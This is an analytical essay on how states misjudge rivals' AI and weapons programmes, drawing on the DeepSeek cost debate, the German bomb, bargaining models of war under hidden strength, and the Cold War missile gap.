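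Much of the relevant information was public. In December 2024 DeepSeek had published a technical report on V3, the model from which it developed R1. The company said training V3 had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $5.6 million. Many commentators took this for the cost of the whole project, though DeepSeek had stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

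DeepSeek's hardware was also disputed. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100 chips, which American export rules barred it from buying. DeepSeek's own figure was 2,048 chips for one training run. Both figures could have been right, because a company can own many more chips than it uses in one run. An American official who had heard only DeepSeek's figure would have overestimated the company's efficiency, while one who had heard only Wang's might have attributed its success to smuggling and overlooked its better algorithms.

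New models from Moonshot AI and Alibaba surprised Washington again in July 2026. Chow reported that they seemed to have cut the American lead from months to weeks for the first time. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," said Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies the competition at the American Enterprise Institute. Those who had expected a lead of many months had underestimated China. But newer American models soon overtook Moonshot's, so anyone who expected July's gap to last would have overestimated it.

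### Why estimates go wrong

Some overestimates begin as a sensible precaution. Groves said that, without positive knowledge to the contrary, he had to assume Germany's best scientists had the full support of its government and industry. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes him as saying that any other assumption "would have been unsound and dangerous".

Suppose that an unnecessary bomb programme is a loss of 1 unit and that letting Germany alone have the bomb is a loss of 19. Building is then worthwhile if the chance of a German bomb is above 5 per cent, the point at which the expected losses are equal (0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1). A government can therefore be right to prepare for a rival's success while thinking it unlikely. Officials go wrong when they report this precautionary assumption as a finding, or keep relying on it after better evidence has arrived.

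People also tend to assume that a rival will follow their own path, which can lead them to overestimate or underestimate that rival. American scientists had concluded that a bomb was practical and expected the Germans to have concluded the same. The Germans had decided that the task was too big for wartime, so they could not believe the Americans had done it. Groves knew how much industry the Manhattan Project had needed and assumed that the Soviet Union would take decades to build as much. In AI, American developers had reached the frontier with very large numbers of chips, which made it easy to think that nobody could get close with fewer.

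Analysts can also misjudge a rival by relying on a measure that no longer tracks progress. Houghton explains that American intelligence judged each country's bomb programme partly by its general scientific reputation. Germany's reputation dated from before many of its leading physicists had fled or left in protest, while the Soviet Union's was lower than it deserved. An article in AI Frontiers warns against depending too heavily on counts of chips and data centres, which reveal little about algorithms. Such counts can also produce a false alarm. In the article's example, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

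Some institutions gain from alarming estimates of a rival. Haydn Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, suggests that armed forces and their suppliers have a reason to overstate threats because fear brings them funding. In the discussion below the essay, he applies this idea to the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s. Soviet leaders assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, although President Nixon had announced the end of the American programme in 1969. The Soviet programme became the largest in history, and officials and industries with a stake in its growth helped to shape how leaders saw the threat. AI companies that want lighter regulation have a similar motive, since a Chinese rival close behind them is a good argument for it. This is a reason to check their estimates, though the estimates may still be correct.

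Secrecy can make all these errors last longer, because it keeps people from correcting one another. The security chief at Los Alamos insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, and the official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his colleagues never had to answer the argument that the project had lost its purpose. But secrecy towards the enemy need not prevent correction. Groves's intelligence organisation was extremely secretive, yet it persuaded American leaders that they had been wrong about Germany. Houghton credits its success to putting spies and scientists under one command that the president and the army's leadership trusted.

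### The argument that experts raced against nobody

Belfield draws a warning for AI from the German bomb and the missile gap. In both cases, he argues, brilliant and well-meaning experts pushed their government into a crash programme because they believed they were racing a dangerous dictatorship, but the rival had decided against one. The main effect was to bring forward the weapons the experts feared, by perhaps a decade for the atomic bomb and five years for large missile forces.

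Belfield fears that AI researchers could make the same mistake by persuading the United States to sprint towards AGI. A sprint that took 0.4 per cent of national income, the Manhattan Project's peak share, would have cost about $84 billion a year when he wrote. He wants no one to start one without strong evidence that a rival is sprinting.

Later in 2022 he and Christian Ruhl made the case to a wider audience in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They accept that some sprints are justified, and that the nuclear scientists were right to push for one given what they knew in 1942, but they criticize the quality of the information behind claims of arms races. They also say AI may be especially prone to false alarms, citing the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who argues that advances in software are relatively easy to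 fake.

Ruhl had criticised the earlier essay in its comments. He thought it suffered from hindsight, since the scientists had to weigh the possibility of Hitler getting the bomb first, and he considered their decision correct. Another reader objected that Belfield had examined two overestimates in detail but only mentioned underestimates, such as that of the Soviet bomb. Belfield replied that he had meant the two stories as a caution and had not tried to show which error was more common.

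The timing of the German decision supports a narrower version of his argument. Until the middle of 1942 Germany had a comparable project and might have expanded it, so the Americans did have a rival. Information from that summer onwards would have been far more valuable. Los Alamos opened only in March 1943, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests that the British might have stopped the whole American project that summer by insisting that there would be no German bomb. This may be too optimistic, given Groves's interest in the Soviet Union.

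The comparison with AI is weaker in one important respect, because outsiders can test a released Chinese model but had no way to test a German bomb. A rival that keeps releasing strong models cannot be as far behind as Germany was in 1944. In 2022 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article dismissed some warnings of an "AI gap", citing the lead of the United States and its allies in chips, research and talent. Four years later, the lead in released models had briefly shrunk to a few weeks.

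Released models are much less informative about a rival's intent than about its capabilities. A company could build the same model to sell software, to reach AGI or to follow a government order to catch up. A government could therefore know roughly how capable its rival is and still be wrong about whether the rival is developing AI as fast as it can.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Several leading Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called it the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was his company's first priority. AI Frontiers notes that the Chinese government aims for world leadership in AI by 2030, that its policies have tended to speed up development, and that companies must assist it when asked. If the government decided to race to build AGI, it could call on capable developers.

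But leading in AI need not mean building AGI. According to AI Frontiers, the major American laboratories all name AGI or superintelligence as their aim, while leading Chinese ones tend to speak of the national strategy. Liang's and Wu's statements show that this contrast is overstated for the companies, though it fits the government better. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* also treats the two countries' strategies as different.

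Chow describes China's approach as "fast following", which means improving quickly on what others have already shown to work. A country can come very close to the leader this way without trying to overtake it. Fast following could also be the first stage of an attempt to overtake, so a shrinking gap is not enough to tell whether a rival is trying to take the lead.

The distribution of China's computing power is also ambiguous evidence of whether China is racing to build AGI. A government in a hurry would probably gather its best chips in a few places for its strongest developers. China has instead spread many of them across the country, and some of its data centres are partly idle. This counts against a national sprint, but American export controls have also limited how many chips China could gather. The same pattern might appear if China wanted to sprint but lacked the chips.

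The public evidence therefore fits a hard commercial race, in which some Chinese companies are aiming for AGI, better than it fits a state programme like the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues also found no clear public sign of a Chinese bid for superintelligence, but they rightly leave room for a secret one. Such a programme would still need chips and skilled people, and Belfield suggests watching for leading researchers who stop publishing, along with unusual use of compute and government spending. Jones used the same kind of clue in reverse when he noticed that German physicists had begun to publish again. But a halt in publishing is a less reliable sign in a commercial industry, because a Chinese company might stop publishing its methods or releasing its best models to keep them from competitors.

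## Why hidden strength can prevent a bargain

A government that misjudges its rival's AI programme might still avoid a conflict over it by negotiating. Fearon explains how such talks can fail even when both sides are rational and neither wants to fight.

### Why a settlement should exist

Two sides that go to war could have agreed on the same outcome beforehand and avoided the losses from fighting. Fearon imagines two people dividing $100, who can instead fight for all of it at a cost of $20 each. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Both are therefore better off with any division that gives each of them more than $30.

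Let the disputed prize be worth 1, let p be state A's chance of winning it in a war, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and its opponent B. War is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both sides prefer peace if A's share is between p − a and p + b. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and its width is the combined cost of fighting, a + b. He measures costs relative to the prize, so if advanced AI made the prize much larger and war no more destructive, the range would shrink as a fraction of the prize.

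The argument assumes that there is a true probability of winning, even if the two sides disagree about it. It also assumes that leaders do not prefer a gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average payoff, and that they can divide the prize or compensate the side that goes without it. Fearon considers these assumptions mild.

Disagreement about the odds can hide the bargaining range. If both people are sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of the $100 gives them both that much. Fearon does not accept ignorance as a full explanation, because if the two pooled what they knew, they would agree on the odds and could find a division they both preferred to fighting. He therefore asks what stops them from sharing the information.

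### A hidden AI advantage

Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and fighting would cost each of them 10. B may have a secret AI advantage, perhaps in cyberattacks. B is "strong" if it has the advantage and "weak" if it does not. Only B knows which it is.

| | B is weak | B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| B's chance of winning | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Value of fighting to B | 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 | 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 |
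| Value of fighting to A | 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 | 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 |
| Shares for B that suit both sides | 20 to 40 | 50 to 70 |

A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights. If A knew that B was weak, it would offer 20 and keep 80. If A knew that B was strong, it would offer 50 and keep 50, which is more than the 30 it could expect from fighting. B would accept in both cases because the offer gives it as much as it could expect from fighting, so there would be no conflict if A knew B's strength.

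Suppose A thinks B is strong with probability q. If A offers 50, B accepts whether it is strong or weak, and A keeps 50. If A offers 20, it keeps 80 when B is weak but has to fight for an expected 30 when B is strong. On average A gets 80(1 − q) + 30q = 80 − 50q, which is more than 50 whenever q is below 0.6. An offer between 20 and 50 would give a weak B more than it needs and still lead to war with a strong B, and an offer below 20 would lead to war with either.

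So A gambles whenever it thinks the chance of a strong B is below 60 per cent, and the gamble leads to war if B is strong. At q = 0.5, the gamble is worth 55 to A, but it leads to war half the time, and each war destroys 20. In those wars A has miscalculated, even though its offer was the best it could make on the evidence it had.

*Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) gives a general formula for this threshold, which is the difference between a strong B's and a weak B's chances of winning, divided by that difference plus both sides' costs. Here that is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. If the secret advantage raised B's chance of winning to 0.9, the threshold would rise to 0.75. A would gamble more readily against a bigger possible advantage because it would have to concede much more to satisfy a B that had it. If war cost each side 20 instead of 10, the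 threshold would fall to about 0.43.

The bottom row of the table shows that no single share suits both sides in both cases. A share of 50 satisfies a strong B, but A would rather fight a weak B than give it so much. Uncertainty about B's costs does not create this problem. If A knew that B's chance of winning was 0.3 but not how much B minded fighting, a share of 30 for B would always be better than war for both. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, by the political scientists Fey and Ramsay, similarly concludes that in a wide class of negotiations, uncertainty about strength makes peace much harder to guarantee than uncertainty about costs does. This is a problem for AI races, where so much of the uncertainty is about what the rival's systems can do.

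A bargain is easier to reach when war would do more damage. If war would do 20 worth of damage to each side, both would accept a share for B of 10 to 50 if B is weak and 40 to 80 if it is strong. A mediator could then propose 45, which is in both ranges, and neither side would have a reason to fight.

### Why B cannot simply tell A

If B is strong, both sides would gain if A knew it. They could agree on 60 for B and 40 for A, which gives each 10 more than war. But if A made a better offer whenever B claimed to be strong, a weak B would make the same claim and get 50 instead of 20. A therefore has no reason to believe the claim.

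Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when making it does not itself leave the speaker worse off. Fearon proves that, when A makes a single offer and does not choose it at random, cheap talk from B changes neither the offer nor the risk of war. To change the offer, B would need evidence that a weak state could not produce, and B might lose its advantage by showing it.

Fearon finds the same difficulty in the crisis that led to the First World War. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but a bluffing Russia would have said much the same, and Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor also had something to hide, and he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war because he did not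 want Germany to look like the aggressor.

The result on cheap talk depends partly on how the two sides bargain. In Fearon's model, A makes the only offer, so it can keep nearly all the gains from peace. In *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, Trager (2013) finds that a demand made through cheap talk can be informative if both sides share those gains and a high demand is not certain to succeed. Under those conditions, a state that asks for more appears more willing to fight. However, this result is about willingness to fight, and a government may be quite sure of its rival's willingness while knowing little about the rival's AI.

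### Can both sides expect to win?

When Russia mobilised its army in 1914, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated (Debs, 2020, *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*). The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, which scholars call mutual optimism. This is a natural explanation for war, but it is puzzling because an opponent's willingness to fight is evidence that the opponent is strong.

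Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, illustrate the puzzle with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins a point from the other player, and each pays a small fee. Alice might think a 4 is good enough, since it beats three of Bob's six possible numbers and loses to only two. But Bob would reason the same way and refuse to play with anything below 4, so if he agrees, her 4 can at best tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too, so he should not play with a 5, which could at best tie. That leaves only a 6, which could only tie with another 6 and lose the fee, so neither should ever agree to play.

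They prove a similar result for war, assuming that war happens only if both sides choose it over a settlement, and that the two sides start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since. If both were willing to fight, each would learn something from the other's willingness. Even knowing this, both would have to expect more from war than from the settlement. That is impossible, because they are dividing the same prize and war causes losses that a settlement avoids.

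The result holds even if leaders ignore some bad news, but it can fail if they start from different beliefs. The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner points out that sports pundits with the same excellent information still predict different outcomes.

Slantchev and Tarar object that Fey and Ramsay let one side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. To show the effect of this assumption, they change the one-offer model so that A can always answer a refusal by reopening talks. A then never has to fight or concede anything, because B cannot attack without A's consent. In a real crisis, B would lose patience and attack. In the ordinary one-offer model, war happens exactly when both sides are optimistic, that is, when A thinks B is probably weak and B knows it is strong.

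Fey and Ramsay had argued that this is not really mutual optimism. Only a strong B refuses an offer of 20, so by the time war begins, A knows it was wrong and would offer 50. It fights only because it cannot make another offer in the model. Slantchev and Tarar reply that A's optimism can survive a refusal if B has more than two possible strengths. Suppose B's chance of winning could be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A thinks there is a one-third chance that it is 0.5 and a one-fifth chance that it is 0.75, which would make B very strong. With costs of 10 each, A first offers 15. If B refuses, A's estimate of the chance that B is very strong rises to only 37.5 per cent. Given another chance, A would offer 40, and a very strong B would refuse that too.

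For AI, it is more realistic to assume that either side can start a conflict alone, since a government does not need its rival's consent to sabotage a data centre. *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) examines this case with an example about an unproven military technology. Each country is equally likely to have the new weapon, a defence against it, or neither. The weapon gives a 90 per cent chance of beating a country with neither, but only a 30 per cent chance against one with the defence. In all other wars, each side has an even chance of winning, and peace gives each country half the prize.

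Countries with the weapon and countries with the defence both expect to win 57 per cent of the time, before they consider what their opponent will do. If the losses from war are small enough, both are optimistic, but only those with the weapon attack. A country with the defence knows that its decision matters only if its opponent has not already attacked, which would mean the opponent has no weapon and the defence is no advantage. Two optimistic countries can therefore stay at peace. A country with the weapon, however, attacks an opponent that has neither the weapon nor the defence and never expected to win. More generally, the possibility that one side is optimistic is enough to create some risk of war.

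In their other example, even two pessimistic countries can go to war. Each has a one-in-three chance of having a weakness that its opponent could exploit. A country without the weakness wins 65 per cent of wars against a country that has it, and all other wars are even. If each side's losses from war equal 10 per cent of the prize, even a country without the weakness expects only 45 per cent of the prize from fighting, less than the 50 per cent it gets from peace. But if it believes that any opponent without the weakness will attack anyway, its own choice matters only against an opponent that has the weakness, and attacking that opponent is worth 55 per cent. Both countries may therefore attack because each expects the other to, even though they could have peace if both expected it.

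### What delay and fighting reveal

A cannot always learn B's strength by starting with a low offer and raising it if B refuses. If a weak B expects A to go from 20 to 50, it will refuse the first offer just as a strong B would, unless it would lose more than 30 by waiting. A then learns nothing from the refusal. Slantchev and Tarar make the related point that, in a crisis, a refusal is informative only if it carries a risk of war.

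Delay helps A learn how strong B is only if waiting hurts a weak B more than a strong one. That may not be true in an AI race, because a country whose systems are improving quickly could gain from every extra month of talks, however weak it is at the start.

Fighting gives better evidence, because a weak state cannot win battles just by claiming to be strong. Suppose A and B have a small clash that does not change their overall strength, and B wins it with probability 0.6 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. If A began at q = 0.5, a victory for B would raise A's estimate to 0.67, and A would offer 50. But a strong B would lose the clash 40 per cent of the time, and A's estimate would then fall to 0.36. If A began at q = 0.2, B would have to win three clashes in a row before A offered 50.

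Fearon notes that a rising state may even seek a war to show that it is stronger than others think. On this view, wars can end once the two sides have learned enough to agree on the odds. Powell argues that long wars are hard to explain this way, because the two sides should learn each other's strength fairly quickly once they are fighting.

### When better information makes conflict more likely

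The risk of war depends on whether A thinks B is more likely to be strong or weak, as well as on how unsure A is. A is equally unsure about B at q = 0.3 and q = 0.7, but the risk is 30 per cent in the first case and zero in the second, where A makes the safe offer.

Whether A gambles also depends on how far apart B's possible strengths are. If B's chance of winning were either 0.4 or 0.5, with equal probability, A could keep 60 by making the safe offer but would average only 55 by gambling, so it would choose peace without learning B's strength. When the two cases are equally likely, A gambles only if the difference between them is worth more than the combined cost of fighting, which is 20 here. This suggests that rivals do not need perfect knowledge of each other's AI to avoid a conflict. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023)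 cites earlier work that also found a greater risk of conflict when a rival's possible strengths are more spread out.

Partial information can raise the risk of war. Suppose A starts at q = 0.7 and is about to make the safe offer when it hears from a spy who is right two times out of three. If the spy reports that B is weak, A lowers its estimate to 0.54 and offers 20. The risk of war rises from zero to about 23 per cent (0.7 × 1/3), which is the chance that B is strong and the spy reports it as weak. A would still want the spy, because its average result improves by 1.3. A spy who was always right would bring the risk back to zero.

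### Is a race for AI a division of anything?

So far the two sides have been dividing a fixed prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that this describes a race for a powerful new technology, because the winner may gain such a large and sudden advantage that it makes little sense to talk about dividing the prize. They quote Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will be "the ruler of the world". The technology could also cause a disaster that harms everyone, and the risk grows as states give up safety for speed. Fearon's model doesn't include this risk, since the only danger in it is that the two sides fail to agree.

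If a prize is worth much less when shared, there may be no way to divide it that both sides prefer to war. Suppose two equally strong states each value the whole prize at 100 but half of it at only 20. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 10 by fighting, so war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each, and both would rather fight than split the prize equally.

Fearon argues that when a prize can't be divided, states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on another issue, or even draw lots. He mentions Mafia families that apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and avoid wars. A fair lottery would be worth 50 to each state, which is better than war. But the loser would have to stop competing and the winner would have to keep any promises it had made. A state that lost the draw might keep developing AI in secret, and a state with an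 overwhelming lead might stop paying compensation. Powell regards indivisible prizes as a commitment problem for similar reasons.

Even when states can divide a prize, the share each receives may change its strength. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin wanted in order to defend Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the islands to demand more, and the two countries went to war. AI chips raise a similar problem, because a government that lets its rival buy more of them as part of a deal also helps the rival build stronger systems.

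Dividing a pie is therefore a reasonable model for negotiations over export controls, inspections or limits on training, but only until one side wins a decisive advantage. It also leaves out developers who decide how fast to go without ever negotiating with their rivals.

### How often hidden strength has caused wars

There is no reliable count of the wars caused by private information, partly because many wars had several causes. Fearon uses the First World War to illustrate both of his main explanations, private information and commitment problems. German leaders misjudged whether Russia and Britain would fight, but they also feared Russia's growing power, which created a commitment problem. Fearon suspects that this fear made them more willing to take a risk they had underestimated. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as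 a preventive war. The political scientist Jack Levy, whom Fearon also cites, argues that preventive motives are rarely enough on their own to cause a war.

The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 is Fearon's best example of hidden military strength. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Through 1903 Russia refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria because it believed that Japan would not dare to attack. Japan could not correct this mistake by boasting of its strength, because the Russians would not have believed the boasts, and explaining its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

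Researchers can test the idea on many cases by studying secret alliances, which give a state strength that its opponent cannot see. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* describes a study by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub that used such alliances to link mutual optimism to conflict. The effect may be larger than they estimated, since their data leave out alliances that are still unknown. They give the example of the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09, in which Serbia underestimated Austria-Hungary because it did not know about German support. That crisis ended without a war, so it is better evidence that secret allies create false optimism than that false optimism leads to fighting.

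Fearon himself gives a strong reason to doubt that hidden capabilities often cause wars between rational states. If they did, leaders should sometimes respond to a stubborn opponent by concluding that it is stronger than they had thought, but he knew of no clear case. Leaders very often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight, and most of the famous miscalculations he lists concern willingness, such as the American failure to foresee that China would defend North Korea. He suggests that disagreements about military strength may come more from the difficulty of judging it than from secrecy.

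How long a war lasts may also indicate its cause. The political scientist Alex Weisiger attributes many of the longest wars to commitment problems, which fits Powell's point that fighting should reveal the information each side lacks. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* likewise predicts that both of Fearon's mechanisms will create a risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, but treats commitment problems as more important. However, AI is harder to observe than an army, so hidden capability could matter more than it did in past wars, particularly if rivals disagree about how much an AI advantage would help in a conflict.

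Even a correct theory would be of limited use in predicting a particular war. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. In the example with A and B, an observer who knew everything A knew, and who put the chance of a strong B at one half, could say only that war was as likely as not unless they also learned whether B was strong.

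## Hiding strength and pretending to have it

In the bargaining example, a weak B gains if A thinks B is strong, so a strong B cannot prove its strength just by announcing it. Bluffing means claiming strength one lacks, concealment means hiding strength one has, and deliberate ambiguity means neither confirming nor denying that one has a capability.

A government or company has reason to exaggerate its AI capabilities when it wants something soon, such as a concession or protection from attack. It has reason to hide them if it fears that rivals would sabotage its work, copy it or find a defence against it.

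### What proof would cost B

A strong B wins 60 per cent of the time, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to it. Suppose its advantage is a secret way into A's military networks, and it can prove this only by showing A the flaw it uses. A then partly fixes the flaw, and B's chance of winning falls to 50 per cent. Fighting is now worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to B, so A offers 40. If B says nothing, it gets 50 whatever A does, because it can always fight. B therefore stays silent, and the two go to war if A gambles that B is weak.

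Both sides would do better if A promised B 55 in return for proof. A would keep 45, more than the 30 it expects from a war with a strong B. But B knows that once A has seen the flaw, A will have no reason to give more than 40, so the two sides face a commitment problem as well as a private information problem.

B has more reason to reveal its strength if it can expect a share of the gains from peace. An even split would give a strong B 60 if proving its strength did not lower its chance of winning, so proof would be worthwhile as long as it lowered that chance by less than 10 percentage points.

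A weak B may not need to lie to get 50 instead of 20. A makes the higher offer whenever it thinks B is more than 60 per cent likely to be strong, so if A already suspects this, a weak B only has to avoid correcting it. The risk is that A responds to the suspicion by attacking, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

### When states reveal secret weapons

A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a cyberattack may be useless once the enemy has fixed its software. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call weapons like the cyberattack clandestine capabilities. A state cannot deter anybody with a weapon it hides. If it only claims to have the weapon, its rival may not believe the claim, and if it demonstrates the weapon, the rival can start work on a defence.

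Many scholars had assumed that states would therefore keep such weapons secret. Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that revealing them can make sense in a long peacetime competition. A state is more likely to reveal a weapon if it has other ways of achieving the same effect and doubts that its rival could respond effectively.

During the Cold War, the United States first hid and later revealed its ability to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s it kept this ability secret because it had no good substitute and expected the Soviet Union to fix the weakness easily. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the Soviet navy moved its submarines closer to home. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of its ability to find them, and American admirals discussed it openly in Congress because they thought the Soviet Union would struggle to build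 quieter submarines. Long says in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (International Security, 2021) that the revelation was fairly effective in shaping the competition. He quotes a former official who wanted to show the Soviets that the "mountain" of American military industry was too high to climb.

Long thinks revealing a weapon during a crisis is usually less useful, because the rival may back down, repair the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. The state that revealed the weapon needs a concession its rival cannot take back. B lacks such a concession when A promises it 55.

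A state can sometimes show what a weapon does without showing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were effective while apparently feeding it false technical details. As of 1988, the CIA had found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends the same approach for naval missiles. A navy could prove that it can hit ships at a certain distance while keeping the technical data secret.

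Appearances can also mislead without any demonstration. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who compared Soviet and American warships. The Soviet ships carried their weapons and antennae in full view on deck, while the American ships stored their missiles inside the hull. The Soviet ships looked more formidable, but the American technology was far better.

Secrecy can also lead a government to misjudge its own strength. Green and Long report that many players in classified American war games lack clearance for the most secret weapons. The organisers ask them to trust that these exist and will work, and one called them "magic pixie dust".

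For AI, these arguments suggest that a state would hide a software flaw its systems had found in a rival's networks, since the rival could fix it quickly. The state could be more open about a large lead in chips, which a rival would need years to match. A better training method is riskier to reveal than most weapons, because a rival could use it to build stronger systems.

### Why a strong state might look weak

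In the autumn of 1950, China wanted to stop American-led United Nations forces from taking over North Korea. Sending its army in openly might have deterred them, but China moved more than 300,000 soldiers into the country in secret. They hid by day, with orders to stand still if an aircraft appeared. American commanders thought they faced at most 70,000 soldiers. They launched an offensive on 24 November, and the Chinese army shattered it.

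Slantchev (2010) argues in *Feigning Weakness* that a visible Chinese army might have prevented the war, but would also have given the Americans a target for their aircraft and a reason to fight harder. Some historians think China wanted to fight, while others think its warnings were credible and the Americans wrongly dismissed them.

In Slantchev's model, a state that may be strong or weak makes a demand, and its opponent accepts or fights. An opponent that fights can also pay for extra preparations, which are worthwhile only against a strong state. A large demand is a sign of strength, so an opponent that rejects one will be prepared to fight a strong state.

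Suppose the prize is 100, war costs each side 10, and extra preparations cost the opponent another 10. A strong state wins 70 per cent of wars against an unprepared opponent and 40 per cent against a prepared one. A weak state wins 30 and 25 per cent respectively. The opponent initially thinks the state is as likely to be strong as weak.

In the equilibrium Slantchev describes, where neither side can gain by changing its plans, a strong state has two equally good choices. It can demand 60, which the opponent refuses 40 per cent of the time, or demand 48, as a weak state would, and be sure of getting it. It chooses the smaller demand a quarter of the time.

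A strong state can feign weakness less often when surprise is more valuable. If its chance of beating an unprepared opponent rises to 80 per cent, it feigns weakness only one time in six, because the opponent has more to fear from surprise and so prepares on weaker evidence. If war does little enough damage, a strong state may even hope that its opponent will reject the small demand and fight unprepared.

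A government cannot assume that a rival lacks advanced AI just because it has not shown any. AI Frontiers suggests that China might spread false information to make its AI look less advanced than it is and so avoid sabotage. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, would also give rivals a reason to hide their progress.

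States can create uncertainty even when neither begins with a secret. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) presents models in which two states know everything about each other until they choose how much to invest in their armed forces. Each then has an incentive to keep the other uncertain, even though this creates a risk of war.

A change to the example with A and B shows how this can happen. Suppose B starts out weak but can secretly buy its advantage for 20. If A were sure that B would buy it, A would offer 50, and B could accept the 50 without buying it. If A were sure that B would not, A would offer 20, and B would do better to buy the advantage and fight, which would leave it with 50 − 20 = 30.

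Neither side can be predictable in equilibrium. B buys the advantage 60 per cent of the time, A offers 50 one time in three, and they go to war 40 per cent of the time. If A could see what B had bought, B would buy the advantage, A would offer 50, and there would be no war.

Arming in secret may appeal most to states that seem to be behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who found that states with a reputation for weakness tend to arm in private to get better terms.

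### The missile gap

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, used the 1957 launch of Sputnik and test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) to support false claims. According to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history of the episode by Bird and Bird, he announced in February 1959 that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". He also boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that when his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles was not so important. What mattered, he said, was that "Americans believed in our power".

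Many Americans did believe in it, and a CIA paper of June 1959 accepted the claim of mass production as fact. The American forecasts of missile numbers had an even weaker basis. In a chapter of Bird and Bird's collection, the journalist Fred Kaplan explains that American analysts predicted in 1956 that the Soviet Union could soon have 500 long-range bombers. By 1957 some CIA analysts had worked out from the numbers on the bombers' tails that the Soviet factory was building about half as many as the US Air Force thought. The intelligence agencies then dropped the bomber forecast and predicted 500 missiles instead, without solid evidence.

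The next table compares an estimate that the American agencies completed in early 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

| Middle of the year | Actual Soviet launchers | Most agencies' estimate | US Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 140 to 200 | 185 |
| 1962 | 38 | 250 to 350 | 385 |
| 1963 | 91 | 350 to 450 | 640 |

The Arms Control Association gives an even lower figure of two deployed missiles at the end of 1960. It also reports that the United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap. The first Soviet ICBM was reliable but huge and hard to handle, so the Soviet Union deployed very few and waited for a better model.

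Some evidence suggested that the estimates were wrong. An expert panel had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet missile tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by late August there had been only 15. CIA analysts calculated that a large missile force would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but they found no trace of such an effort. The Air Force replied that American spy planes had not photographed enough of the country. It was difficult to prove that the missiles did not exist without looking everywhere they might be.

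The first successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier spy-plane flights. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. Better satellite pictures that summer supported his report, and in September the American agencies cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25.

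Khrushchev gained little from the bluff. In the winter of 1958–59 he gave the Western powers six months to accept his terms for a German peace treaty, but they stayed united and he let the deadline pass. The bluff may have helped to deter an attack while his missile force was tiny, though it is hard to know whether anyone would have attacked without it.

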